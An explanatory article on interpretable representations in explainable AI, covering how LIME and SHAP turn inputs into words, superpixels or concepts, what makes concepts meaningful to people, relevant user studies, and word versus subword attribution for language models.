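# Interpretable representations: explaining model predictions through words, object parts and other human-meaningful concepts

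## What is an interpretable representation, and what does an explanation do with it?

An interpretable representation restates a machine-learning model's input in units that people understand, such as the words of a sentence, the regions of a photograph or a named band of ages. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence use these units to explain why a model made a particular prediction. The model itself still works with its own numbers, and the units are used only in the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gave the idea its usual form as part of LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining single predictions of any classifier. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used the same idea in a second method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Most later researchers either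 build on these two methods or criticize them.

### What the model receives

A model's raw features are the values it receives as input. An image classifier receives a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels as 196,608 numbers, which are the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel. A language model receives a sentence as a sequence of integer codes, each standing for a word or part of a word, and converts each code into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

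Nothing prevents a program from scoring each raw feature. It might report that the green value in row 112, column 87 added 0.0003 to the probability of "dog". The score could be perfectly correct and still be useless, because nobody holds any view about that pixel which the score could confirm or upset. Sheer number is a further problem. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no user can follow a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even with every weight open to inspection. Cutting the list down to the ten largest scores makes it shorter, but it is still a list of pixels. (Tables of records are easier in this respect, since a column such as height or weight already means something.)

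Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it got 94% of unseen test messages right. When they explained one of its predictions in words, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. A reader without statistical training can see that the classifier relies on words that have nothing to do with atheism or Christianity, and that it will fail on messages from elsewhere.

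### From an input to a row of ones, and back

Ribeiro and colleagues write the original input as x, a list of d real numbers, and pair it with a binary vector x′, a list of d′ ones and zeros. Each entry of x′ stands for one unit and is 1 if that unit is present and 0 if it is absent. The input being explained has all its units, so its binary vector is all ones.

If each word in the sentence "It was not good" is a unit, the forward mapping turns the sentence into (1, 1, 1, 1). Switching off the third entry gives the mask (1, 1, 0, 1), and the reverse mapping turns that mask into "It was good", which a sentiment classifier can score like any other text. The mask (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes "not good". Four words allow sixteen masks, and the reverse mapping turns each mask into exactly one text.

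A row of four ones holds less information than the sentence it represents. The reverse mapping can restore the text only because someone built it for this sentence alone, which is why Lundberg and Lee write it as h with a subscript x. The third entry means "not" here but could mean something else in another sentence. According to Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, the mapping must store the word order for a text, and the position and original pixels of every segment for an image. Once the rules are fixed, the conversion is deterministic in both directions for text and images, but not for numerical records, because many different measurements fall into the same band.

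### How LIME uses the masks

LIME assumes that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply around one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a short formula, called a surrogate model, to the results. Surrogate models are older than LIME (Craven and Shavlik were extracting decision trees from neural networks in 1996), but the binary units let researchers apply them to images and text.

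*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) uses a photograph that the image classifier Inception v3 labels "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. A segmentation algorithm divides the photograph into 11 superpixels, or connected patches of similar pixels, which serve as the units of the interpretable representation.

LIME then samples masks. For images, it draws 1,000 masks by default, switching each superpixel on or off with equal probability (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). For text, it picks how many distinct words to drop, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones (*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, 2020). Dropping a word removes every occurrence of it from the document. The reverse mapping rebuilds an image or a text from each mask, and the model scores it. LIME is called "model-agnostic" because it uses only these scores and needs no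 access to the model's internals.

Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so LIME gives each mask a weight. In the image version, a mask with a share t of its units switched off has the weight

$$\pi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25.$$

For the dog photograph, this comes to 0.98 with one segment missing, about 0.5 with half of them missing and 0.02 with only one left. Calling the surrogate "local" is somewhat questionable, because it is hardly ever trained on images with only one or two segments missing. If an image has 72 superpixels and a coin flip decides whether each one is switched off, about 95% of masks switch off between 28 and 44 of them.

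Last comes the fit. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

$$\sum_{k} \pi_k \left( f(h_x(z'_k)) - g(z'_k) \right)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where f is the explained model, the z′ are the masks and Ω is a penalty on complexity. In the original design g is a sparse linear model with at most K non-zero weights: a procedure called Lasso chooses the K units, and ordinary least squares then sets their weights. The standard image implementation uses ridge regression instead, which shrinks the weights without forcing any of them to zero, and displays only the top few. Each weight is the attribution of one unit. In the dog photograph segment 3 gets about 0.4 and the neighbouring segment 7 about 0.3.

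Garreau and Mardaoui showed that if the kernel is so wide that all masks count equally, the weight of a superpixel approaches the model's average output over the masks that include it, minus the average over those that leave it out. That is a sensible quantity, but adding up such averages can misstate particular cases. When Sokol and Flach hid every segment of the dog except segment 3, the classifier still gave "Eskimo dog" 77%. Restoring segment 7 as well raised this by only four points, to 81%, although a reader would have expected about thirty from the weights. This may be partly because their way of hiding segments left much of the dog visible. A linear surrogate would have trouble anyway, because it cannot represent that two neighbouring segments carry much the same evidence.

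Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate that must answer a stated set of queries about the system, and defines its error as the expected gap between its answers and the true ones. If even the best surrogate of the permitted kind has a large error, that kind is unsuitable. In LIME the queries are the masks, so a surrogate can predict the model's output on every mask and still miss what drives the model. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No list of present and absent superpixels can explain that label, because the tint is not confined to any one superpixel.

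### The Shapley value and KernelSHAP

LIME's weighting of the masks is only a reasonable guess. Lundberg and Lee instead wrote down the properties attributions should have and asked which attributions must follow. They found the answer in cooperative game theory, in a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the units and the payoff is the model's output.

Start with every unit absent and put them back one at a time, noting how much the output changes when unit i arrives. The Shapley value of i is that change averaged over all possible orders of arrival. For M units, with S running over the sets that do not contain i,

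$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left( f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \right).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier estimates how likely a review is to be positive, and that only two words in "It was not good" affect its output. The output is 0.5 without either word, 0.9 with only "good", 0.4 with only "not", and 0.1 with both. Adding "good" before "not" raises the output by 0.4, and adding it after "not" lowers the output by 0.3. The Shapley value of "good" is the average of these two changes, +0.05. For "not", the changes are −0.1 and −0.8, which average to −0.45. "It" and "was" get zero. Adding all the Shapley values to the starting output of 0.5 gives 0.1, the output for the full sentence.

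Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy. They add missingness (a unit absent from the original input gets zero) and consistency (if the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall). For a given reverse mapping, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy all three. An ordinary regression can fail local accuracy. When fitted to all sixteen masks of the sentence with equal weights, it again produces +0.05 and −0.45, but its starting value is 0.675, so it predicts 0.275 for the sentence, which the model scores at 0.1.

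The exact calculation needs the model's output for every mask. That means 2,048 masks for 11 segments and more than a thousand million for 30. KernelSHAP is Lundberg and Lee's way round this, and it looks very much like LIME: sample masks, rebuild inputs, query the model, fit a weighted linear regression. What changes is the weight, which for a mask with s units present is

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}.$$

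They proved that a regression with these weights over all masks, without a complexity penalty, returns the Shapley values, while a regression over a sample of masks estimates them. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full one, so the fitted linear model must match the original model's output on both. With 11 segments, a mask that keeps one segment gets the same weight as a mask that removes one, and 126 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. Nearly empty pictures are therefore among the most informative in KernelSHAP, whereas LIME gives them almost no weight.

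Estimators have since improved. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) proposes drawing the mask size uniformly and then drawing a random mask of that size, much as LIME did for text. It proves accuracy guarantees for a number of model queries that grows only slightly faster than the number of units. The method improves on KernelSHAP most when there are many units and few queries. Better sampling brings the estimates closer to the Shapley values of the chosen units, but it does not fix a poor choice of units.

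### Units, removal rule, surrogate

LIME and KernelSHAP share most of their components, so it makes sense to treat an explainer as a set of replaceable parts. *bLIMEy* (short for "build LIME yourself"), by Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), splits surrogate explainers into a representation, a sampling step and a step that generates the explanation, and treats LIME as one of many possible combinations. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) covers a wider family of methods and divides them by how they remove features, which model behaviour they study and how they summarise each feature's effect.

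Three choices most affect the explanation a person reads. The first is the units, such as words or phrases in a text, and patches or whole objects in an image. The second is the removal rule, which determines what a zero in the mask does to the input. Deleting a word leaves text that a classifier can still process, but an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so LIME paints over the segment. SHAP treats an absent feature as one whose value is unknown, and averages the model's output over the values it might have had. The third choice is the surrogate model and its weights.

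A different surrogate can capture interactions that a linear formula misses. In the invented example, "good" raises the output when "not" is absent and lowers it when "not" is present, which no single weight can express. A small decision tree that splits first on "not" and then on "good" reproduces all four outputs exactly. Sokol and Flach built LIMEtree this way and show that under certain conditions its trees match the model perfectly on the binary units. A tree also permits other forms of explanation, such as "without 'not', the output would have been 0.9". However, a tree that follows every interaction among 11 segments could need up to 2,048 leaves, which is too many to read.

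### Which question the explanation answers

In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) claim that an interpretable representation not only affects readability but also "defines the question that the explanation answers", a claim they kept in their 2024 paper. For LIME, Sokol and colleagues describe this question as whether a word or superpixel has a positive or negative effect on the prediction, compared with its removal. Every such question compares a fact (the unit as it stands) with a foil (whatever the removal rule puts in its place), both of which the representation defines.

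The invented classifier shows how the choice of units changes an explanation. With single words as units, "good" gets +0.05, and a reader would conclude that the word hardly matters. If "not" and "good" form one unit, which Sokol and Flach allow even for words that are not adjacent, the pair gets −0.4, the entire difference between the sentence and the empty text. Both numbers are correct for the same model. The +0.05 is the average effect of "good" across sentences with and without "not", while the −0.4 is the effect of the whole phrase.

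Garreau and Mardaoui found the same effect in images, using a detector simple enough to analyse completely. It outputs 1 if all the pixels in a certain shape are lit and 0 otherwise. When the shape lies inside one superpixel, LIME gives that superpixel a weight of about 1. When the segmentation splits the shape among p superpixels, each gets a weight of about 1/2^(p−1), or 1/8 if there are four. Their experiments on a handwritten digit agree with the formula. Someone who compared the two explanations without knowing about the segmentation would think the detector had become much less sensitive to the shape.

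The claim needs one qualification, which the same detector illustrates. If absent superpixels turn black, the Shapley value of each of the four pieces is a quarter. This differs from the LIME value by a factor of two, even though both calculations use the same units and removal rule, because LIME and the Shapley formula average over the masks differently. So the representation determines which units are explained and what they are compared with, but the surrogate and its weights still determine how the model's outputs on many masked images are combined into one number.

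Whatever units an explanation uses, it describes the model rather than the world. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can give non-zero importance to suppressor variables, inputs that have no relation of their own to the outcome but help a model cancel noise in other inputs. A doctor who took such a weight as a sign of disease would be misreading it, even if it described the model faithfully.

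### Where the methods stand

LIME and SHAP are old by the standards of machine learning, but people still use them and researchers still modify them. Knab, Marton and colleagues (*Which LIME should I trust?*, 2025) found 21,343 papers citing the LIME paper by January 2025. They sort LIME's known faults into five groups: samples that do not represent the neighbourhood of the input, surrogates that fail to match the model, explanations that users find hard to read, results that change from run to run, and slow computation. Of the 48 variants in their table, about 30 are marked as changing how LIME samples, and 18 as changing the step that makes the units. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) says researchers have focused mainly on the surrogate model. By either account, researchers have given the units less attention than the rest of the method.

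It is hard to judge how much the variants help. Knab and colleagues could find code for only about half of them, and many of the papers compare their method only with the original LIME, so they don't show whether one variant works better than another.

Sokol and Flach complained that researchers tend to adopt the representations used by the first explainers without asking whether they suit the problem. A study of lung-cancer diagnosis, *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026), still explains its classifiers with LIME's default superpixel segmentation, 1,000 masks and a ridge surrogate. This segmentation groups pixels by colour and position, so the patches it draws on a scan may not correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise.

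## What makes a concept meaningful to people, and how is that measured?

Concepts are properties and parts that people can recognise across different inputs, such as "striped" or "wheel". Many methods find candidate concepts by grouping image regions or picking out patterns of activity inside a network, but people may not recognise what these methods find. A radiologist who does not recognise a patch on a scan, for example, cannot say whether a model was right to rely on it. Researchers therefore need criteria for a meaningful concept and ways to check whether a candidate meets them.

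Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed three criteria for concepts and trained a network to satisfy them. Fidelity means that describing an input through concepts keeps the relevant information, so the network had to rebuild the input from its concept scores. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to describe an input, so a penalty kept most of the scores at zero for any one input. Grounding means that people can understand each concept immediately, so the paper illustrates each concept with the training examples that activated it most.

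A program can check fidelity and diversity without human input. Grounding is more subjective, because a person still has to work out what the examples have in common. It also combines several requirements, and a concept can meet one but fail another.

### Can people see it, name it and tell it apart?

People must be able to perceive a concept for it to be meaningful to them. They can see that a beak is yellow, but they may not be able to tell two nearly identical shades of yellow apart. A standard digital image can encode more than 16 million colours, and people can distinguish only about 10 million, according to *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2021).

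Different people should also give the concept much the same name. Nearly everyone who sees ten pictures of wheels will write "wheel". If the highlighted part of each picture is instead a line curving upwards, one person might write "curve", another "smile" and a third "bowl". It is debatable whether such a concept has failed. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) told participants in its user study that a concept can be visually clear even when it is hard to name. That seems right for an explanation in pictures, but an explanation in words needs a name for the concept.

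The examples of a concept should have something recognizable in common. FaCT is an image classifier that computes its answers from concepts it has learned. One of these concepts picks out helmets in photographs of many kinds of object, and a person can see at once what the examples share. The user study also showed participants a counterexample, in which the highlighted parts of several images were all black but other black areas in the same images were not highlighted, so "black" did not fully describe the concept.

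Parchami-Araghi and colleagues turned this criterion into a number, the C²-score. They pass each image through DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and average its feature vectors over the highlighted pixels to get one vector e for that image. If s is the share of the concept's total activation that falls on an image, the consistency of the concept over all pairs of different images I and J is

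$$\sum_{I \neq J} s_I\, s_J \cos(e_I, e_J).$$

They then subtract the consistency of a "concept" that highlights random areas. This baseline is close to zero when the images come from all classes, but about 0.40 when they all come from one class, because photographs of the same kind of object resemble each other. Without the subtraction, a method that makes separate concepts for each class would score well for that reason alone. FaCT's concepts reach 0.37 on average, while the network's own channels (the separate outputs of a layer) reach 0.09. The score measures similarity with DINOv2 instead of human judgment, but it agreed fairly well with people. Its ranking of concepts correlated positively with the ratings of all 38 participants, and above 0.7 for 20 of them.

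A concept should be distinct from the others on the list. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o to propose concepts for classes such as bird species. GPT-4o proposed clearly different concepts for the green heron, "yellow legs" and "white throat stripe", but overlapping ones for the red-winged blackbird, "black beak" and "black pointed beak". If an explanation scored the overlapping concepts separately, a reader would have to add the two scores to tell how much the beak mattered, and might not realise this.

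### The level of detail people use

A kitchen chair is also a chair and a piece of furniture, but most people who see a picture of one call it a chair (Corter and Gluck, 1992). Psychologists call this preferred level of generality the basic level, and the classic evidence for it comes from *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis et al., 1976).

They gave 200 students the names of objects at three levels of generality and asked them to write down the attributes of each. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven other students then corrected the lists. The table gives the average number of attributes left per object at each level.

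| Category | General name | Middle level | Specific kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture (e.g. chair, kitchen chair) | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Musical instrument (e.g. guitar, folk guitar) | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Vehicle (e.g. car, sports car) | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Bird (e.g. sparrow, song sparrow) | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

People could name nothing that all furniture has in common, but they named an average of seven things shared within categories such as tables, lamps and chairs. More specific categories, such as kitchen chairs and floor lamps, added less than one more. The pattern was similar when other students described the movements they make with each object. They listed one common movement for furniture, 11.7 for categories like tables and chairs, and 12.3 for the more specific kinds.

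Rosch and colleagues explain this with cue validity. The validity of an attribute as a cue to a category is the probability that something belongs to the category, given that it has the attribute. For a whole category c with attributes a, they add these up:

$$V(c) = \sum_{a} P(c \mid a).$$

"Furniture" scores low because its members share few attributes. "Kitchen chair" scores low because its attributes are poor cues. A seat and a back suggest a chair, but hardly distinguish kitchen chairs from living-room chairs. "Chair" avoids both problems. The levels also seem to differ in the kind of attributes they have, as *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (Tversky and Hemenway, 1984) reported. In Rosch's own lists, the general categories had few attributes, mostly functions, and the specific kinds added almost nothing but adjectives.

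The result for birds surprised Rosch and colleagues. Anthropological work on plant and animal names had led them to expect the jump in known attributes at "sparrow", but their students knew 14 things about birds in general and added only two for particular birds. Rosch and colleagues wondered whether a fish specialist would place the basic level lower. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later found that experts use more specific names as often as basic ones in their own field, so the right level for an explanation depends partly on its reader.

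"Chair" is therefore a better concept than "furniture" or "ladder-back dining chair" for explaining why a model labelled a photograph "kitchen". The evidence from Rosch and colleagues applies only partly, because they tested names of whole objects, and explanations often use parts, colours and textures. Explanations for text involve a similar choice, and researchers have compared highlighted words with highlighted sentences.

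### Relevance and length

A concept can pass every test so far and still be useless because it is irrelevant to the question. Suppose someone asks why a classifier labelled a bird a green heron instead of a red-winged blackbird. "White throat stripe" helps to answer this, but "feathers" does not because both birds have them, even though everyone can see feathers and agrees on the word. "Feathers" would be a good answer if the question were why the classifier labelled the image a bird instead of a fish.

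Relevance is easily confused with plausibility. The word "Posting" seemed an absurd reason to classify a message as atheist, but users of that classifier needed to know about it. If people kept only the concepts they expected a model to use, they would discard evidence of its faults.

The list also has to be short enough to use. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows an explanation of the label "bedroom" that is too long. It begins with +4.2 for "bed" and −1.5 for "coffee table" and continues through 37 concepts to −0.1 for "flower". The concepts are ordinary words, but hardly anyone could keep all the weights in mind. The methods examined in the paper use even larger vocabularies, from 112 to 1,197 concepts.

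In one study, 125 people recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk were divided into four groups. Three groups saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could find in each. The fourth group saw example images instead of concepts. Afterwards, all participants saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model's prediction and chose the length they preferred.

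| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s |
| Share of the concepts present that people found | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Share of participants who preferred this length | 28% | 33% | 21% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, but nobody did the ticking task with more than 32, so this limit rests mainly on the preference question, in which only 6% chose 64 concepts. Most of the loss in recognition had already happened by 16. Based on the ticking results alone, one would probably recommend about eight concepts.

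The limit applies to lists that a reader has to check item by item. A 40-word sentence has 40 units, but Sokol and Flach argue that a text explanation of it is still readable, because the explanation can colour the words in place and never has more units than the sentence has words.

### A concept people understand may not be one the model uses

These criteria all concern people, and none of them measures whether the model uses the concept, which is a matter of faithfulness. According to the review *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), *Towards Robust Interpretability* separates the two. It says that the explanation as a whole should be explicit, faithful and stable, and it uses fidelity, diversity and grounding as criteria for choosing the concepts. Fidelity compares the concepts with the input, while faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. A list that described everything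 in a photograph would have perfect fidelity, even if the model had used little of that information.

Ramaswamy and colleagues give a good example of how an explanation can be meaningful to people without being faithful to the model. They explained one scene classifier twice with the same method, which finds concepts that go together with the model's predictions on a set of labelled photographs. With photographs from the ADE20k collection, the top concepts for "hockey arena" were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With photographs from Pascal, another collection, they were "plaything" and "road". Both lists consist of familiar words. The model and method were the same, so the difference must come from the photographs and their labels. The first list looks much more sensible, but that isn't evidence that it is faithful to the model.

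A second test compared how easily a network can detect scenes with how easily it can detect the concepts that supposedly explain them. Simple classifiers were trained on the internal features of an image network and scored on average precision, adjusted for how common each label is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3. The five concepts that an existing method used to explain it all scored lower: "toilet" 39.9, "shower" 18.8, "countertop" 12.6, "bathtub" 11.1 and "screen door" 9.6. If a network can detect bathrooms much more reliably than showers, it probably does not recognise a bathroom by finding the shower first. All ten sampled scenes had at least one concept among their top five that was harder to detect than the scene itself.

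The test is indirect because it used features from a different network than the one being explained, although features trained on the scenes themselves made no significant difference. Passing it would also be inconclusive, because a model may detect a concept well without using it, or its score for the concept may carry information beyond the concept's name.

### When the model relies on something nobody can see

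In the opposite and more awkward mismatch, a model depends on a cue that people cannot perceive. Wang and colleagues tested a classifier on images of faces, half of them real and half generated by StyleGAN, and it told the two apart with 99.97% accuracy. When they smoothed the test images with a filter that removes fine texture but keeps edges, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level. The classifier had relied on high spatial frequencies, meaning rapid changes in brightness from one pixel to the next, which people see poorly.

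Heatmaps of the classifier's attention covered large, diffuse areas of the faces and didn't help viewers understand it. They also reflected the model poorly. Deleting the 20% of pixels ranked highest by the heatmap left accuracy at about 99%, while deleting a random 20% reduced it to chance. Wang and colleagues explain that the cue runs through the whole image, so scattered deletions disrupt it but deletions concentrated in a few places do not. No list of superpixels can explain the sepia tint either, although people can see the tint, unlike this cue.

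One response is to show the cue in a form that people can perceive. Wang and colleagues did this when they looked for the cause. They plotted how strongly each spatial frequency occurs in an image, and at high frequencies the curves for real and generated faces separate clearly. Anyone who can read the plot can therefore check a cue that nobody can check by looking at a face.

FaCT offers some support for showing people more, because highlighting where a concept acts raised its ratings most for simple patterns such as backgrounds and curves. But those patterns were already visible once people knew where to look, and highlighting would not have helped with the faces.

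Wang and colleagues prefer instead to remove the model's reliance on the cue. They also smoothed the training images and trained a new classifier, which reached 98.57% accuracy. Its heatmaps highlighted mismatched earrings, odd teeth and eyes, and bubble-like flaws. Deleting the top 20% of pixels now reduced accuracy nearly to chance, while deleting pixels at random left it at about 75%, so these heatmaps did reflect what the model relied on. The approach works only if the images also contain visible cues that separate the classes.

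Removing the high-frequency cue lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, which on a test set of 3,000 images means about 43 errors instead of one. It is a sensible way to design a model, but it produces a different classifier, whose heatmaps do not explain the one already in use. Someone deciding whether to trust the first detector needs to know that it relies on high frequencies, because a little smoothing makes it useless. The second detector is the better choice for teaching people to spot fake faces.

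### Two recent user studies

ConEx and FaCT both come with user studies of whether people understand the concepts, and the two teams measured quite different things.

Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with two earlier methods for finding concepts automatically, ACE and MCD. Each of the 58 participants saw concepts from all three methods, for five classes of object. In each trial, a participant saw a photograph with one concept highlighted, next to five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated with typical image samples. Participants were asked to choose the candidate that matched the highlighted concept. If unsure, they could choose up to three, or none. Participants also marked which candidates they found recognisable and described those in a word or two.

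To compare the descriptions, Elisha and colleagues converted them into word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. Descriptions of the same concept by different people should then be close together, and descriptions of different concepts far apart.

| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Concepts that people recognised | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
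| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on every measure, and its lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant. The last two rows are the most informative. For ACE, two people's descriptions of the same concept were hardly more alike than their descriptions of two different concepts (0.41 against 0.34), and MCD did no better. For ConEx, the gap was 0.24. MCD's results also show why one measure is not enough. People recognised at least as many of its concepts as of ACE's (the difference was not significant), but they matched far fewer of them correctly, probably because its concepts resembled each other too much.

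The matching scores are hard to judge on their own, because a random guess is right 20% of the time with one choice and up to 60% with three. Word vectors also treat "black" and "white" as similar, because the two words appear in the same contexts. ConEx has an advantage in naming, since its concepts begin as phrases from GPT-4o, which a second program then locates in the images. ACE and MCD begin with image regions or network activity, which people have to name afterwards. ConEx's approach helps if the aim is an explanation that people can put into words, but it also means that ConEx cannot find any concept GPT-4o did not suggest.

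FaCT uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a layer's activity through thousands of learned concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. To test whether these concepts make more sense to people than a network's channels do, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drew 100 concepts at random from an early layer and 100 from a late one, with 30 channels from each layer as a baseline. For each concept and channel, they made a figure showing the ten images that activated it most, with the responsible pixels highlighted. They also made a second version of every FaCT figure without the highlighting.

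Each of the 38 volunteers rated 46 figures from 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent the concept was. Nobody saw both versions of the same concept. FaCT's concepts scored well above the channels in both layers. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drew the concepts at random, so the result does not depend on a few handpicked successes.

The effect of the highlighting is less certain. Ratings of early-layer concepts rose by about half a point on average with highlighting, and a few rose by 2.5 points or more. But Parchami-Araghi and colleagues plot this effect only for concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting. With about four raters per figure, some concepts will get a low average by chance, and a new group of raters would score them higher even if the figure stayed the same.

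A rating also gives less information than a description. Two people can both give a figure five points while one has "fur" in mind and the other "brown". The one- or two-word answers in the ConEx study would reveal that disagreement. However, a pattern that is easy to see but hard to name could still score well in the FaCT study.

### Does agreement on a concept help anyone do anything?

People may all agree that a highlighted region is a beak without being any better at predicting the model's behavior, correcting the model or doing their own work. Neither the ConEx study nor the FaCT study tests whether people get better at these things. Matching a highlighted region to a candidate only tests how people interpret the explanation.

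To test whether concepts help people predict a model's output, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants to tick the concepts in a photograph and then say which of four scenes the model had predicted. The interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each scene. Choosing the scene with the highest total gave the right answer 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts, 63.2% with 16 and 63.6% with 32. A fourth group, which saw ten example images for each scene and no concepts, got 60.0% right and took only 11.6 seconds per photograph. The gap of under five points is weak evidence that concepts gave any advantage, because each group had only about 31 people and scores varied widely (standard deviations of 22 to 30 points).

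The study used only photographs for which the correct ticks would have produced the model's answer, so a participant who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The 35-point shortfall therefore came from mistakes in recognising concepts, which suggests that recognition matters a great deal. Yet between the short list and the long one, the share of concepts that people found fell by 15 points while their accuracy fell by about one, so a recognition score from one list does not reliably predict how well people will do with another. Perhaps each mistake matters less when there are more weights to add up.

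So the objection holds against any claim that concepts are useful based only on whether people can recognize or name them. Those measures still matter, because a person who cannot find a concept in the picture cannot use it. People also want explanations for reasons other than predicting the model's output. A list of concepts could expose a faulty classifier, as the word "Posting" did, without helping anyone guess the next prediction.

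People's impressions cannot replace such tests. In the study of fake faces, 84 participants compared heatmaps from the two classifiers and chose the one closer to their idea of why each image was fake. The classifier trained on smoothed images received 71% of the votes. Afterwards, 73.2% of participants felt they had become better at recognising fake faces, but Wang and colleagues did not measure whether they had.

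## Should text be explained by subwords, words, phrases or sentences?

Language models process text as tokens, which are often smaller than words, while people often find meaning in combinations of words. An explanation can therefore score subword tokens, words, phrases or whole sentences, and the choice can lead to quite different explanations of the same prediction.

### Why language models split words

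A language model stores a vector for every entry in its vocabulary. A vocabulary of whole words would need separate vectors for "ailment" and "ailments", and would still have no vector for a new surname or a misspelling. A vocabulary of single letters would be tiny, but every text would become several times longer. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) describes both problems. Subword tokens are the usual compromise. A program called a tokenizer keeps common words whole and builds rarer ones from frequent fragments.

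*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reports that the tokenizer of BERT, a widely used language model from Google, splits "ailments" into "ai", "##lm" and "##ents". The hash signs mark a fragment that continues a word. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) gives the example of "Himalayas" becoming "Himal" and "ayas".

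The tokenizer selects fragments by frequency, so they may not mean anything. A score for "lm" is hardly more useful than a score for a pixel, and a reader might mistake "ai" for an abbreviation.

### From fragments to words

If an explainer has scored the fragments of a word, their scores have to be combined into one score for the word. Suppose "ai" gets +0.03, "##lm" +0.02 and "##ents" +0.25, while "pain", which the tokenizer keeps whole, gets +0.15. Summing the fragment scores gives "ailments" 0.30, making it the most important word in the text, but averaging them gives it only 0.10, so "pain" becomes the most important.

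Summing subword scores preserves the local accuracy of Shapley values, while averaging breaks it and leaves 0.20 of the 0.30 in the example unattributed. But scores from sampling methods such as KernelSHAP each contain some random error, which accumulates when they are summed. A rare word split into five fragments is therefore more likely than a common word to reach the top or bottom of the list by chance.

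Researchers have not settled on a rule for combining the scores of word fragments. Zafar and colleagues summed them to score a sentence, but averaged them to decide which words to highlight in their user study. According to *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), earlier researchers who explained generated text either left the fragments separate or used simple rules such as the average or the maximum.

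Amara and colleagues suggest averaging too, but they also propose an alternative that makes it unnecessary. In a Shapley calculation, all the fragments of a word can count as a single player, so the explainer removes them together and gets one score for the word. This also avoids nonsense inputs. Removing only "##lm" from "ailments" leaves "aients", and the model's response to that is weak evidence of how it uses the idea of illness.

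Whole words may be too coarse to describe a model that works with subword tokens. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), a preprint, compares word and subword explanations of Tev1-0.8B, a small classifier that returns probabilities for a given set of answers without writing any text. The 100 inputs were pairs of sentences, which the model classified by whether one followed from the other, and artificial notes about emergency patients, which it classified by urgency. Each task had a three-way version and a yes-or-no version. Four methods ranked the words, and then the subword tokens, by importance: LIME, KernelSHAP, a log-odds version of KernelSHAP, and a method that removes one unit at a time.

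To test a ranking, Delaunay removed the top-ranked units and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell, averaged over removals of 1% to 50% of the units. This average fall is called comprehensiveness, and a larger value means a better ranking. For KernelSHAP on the three-way sentence task, comprehensiveness was 0.658 with words and 0.662 with subword tokens. The largest difference across all four methods and four tasks was 0.020. For sufficiency, which is the probability lost when only the top-ranked units remain, the largest difference was 0.037.

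Removing units at random did slightly more damage with subword tokens than with words, perhaps because it broke more words apart. With this random effect subtracted, words did slightly better than subword tokens in all sixteen comparisons. So scoring whole words seems to lose nothing, although the evidence is narrow, since it comes from one small model and 100 English inputs.

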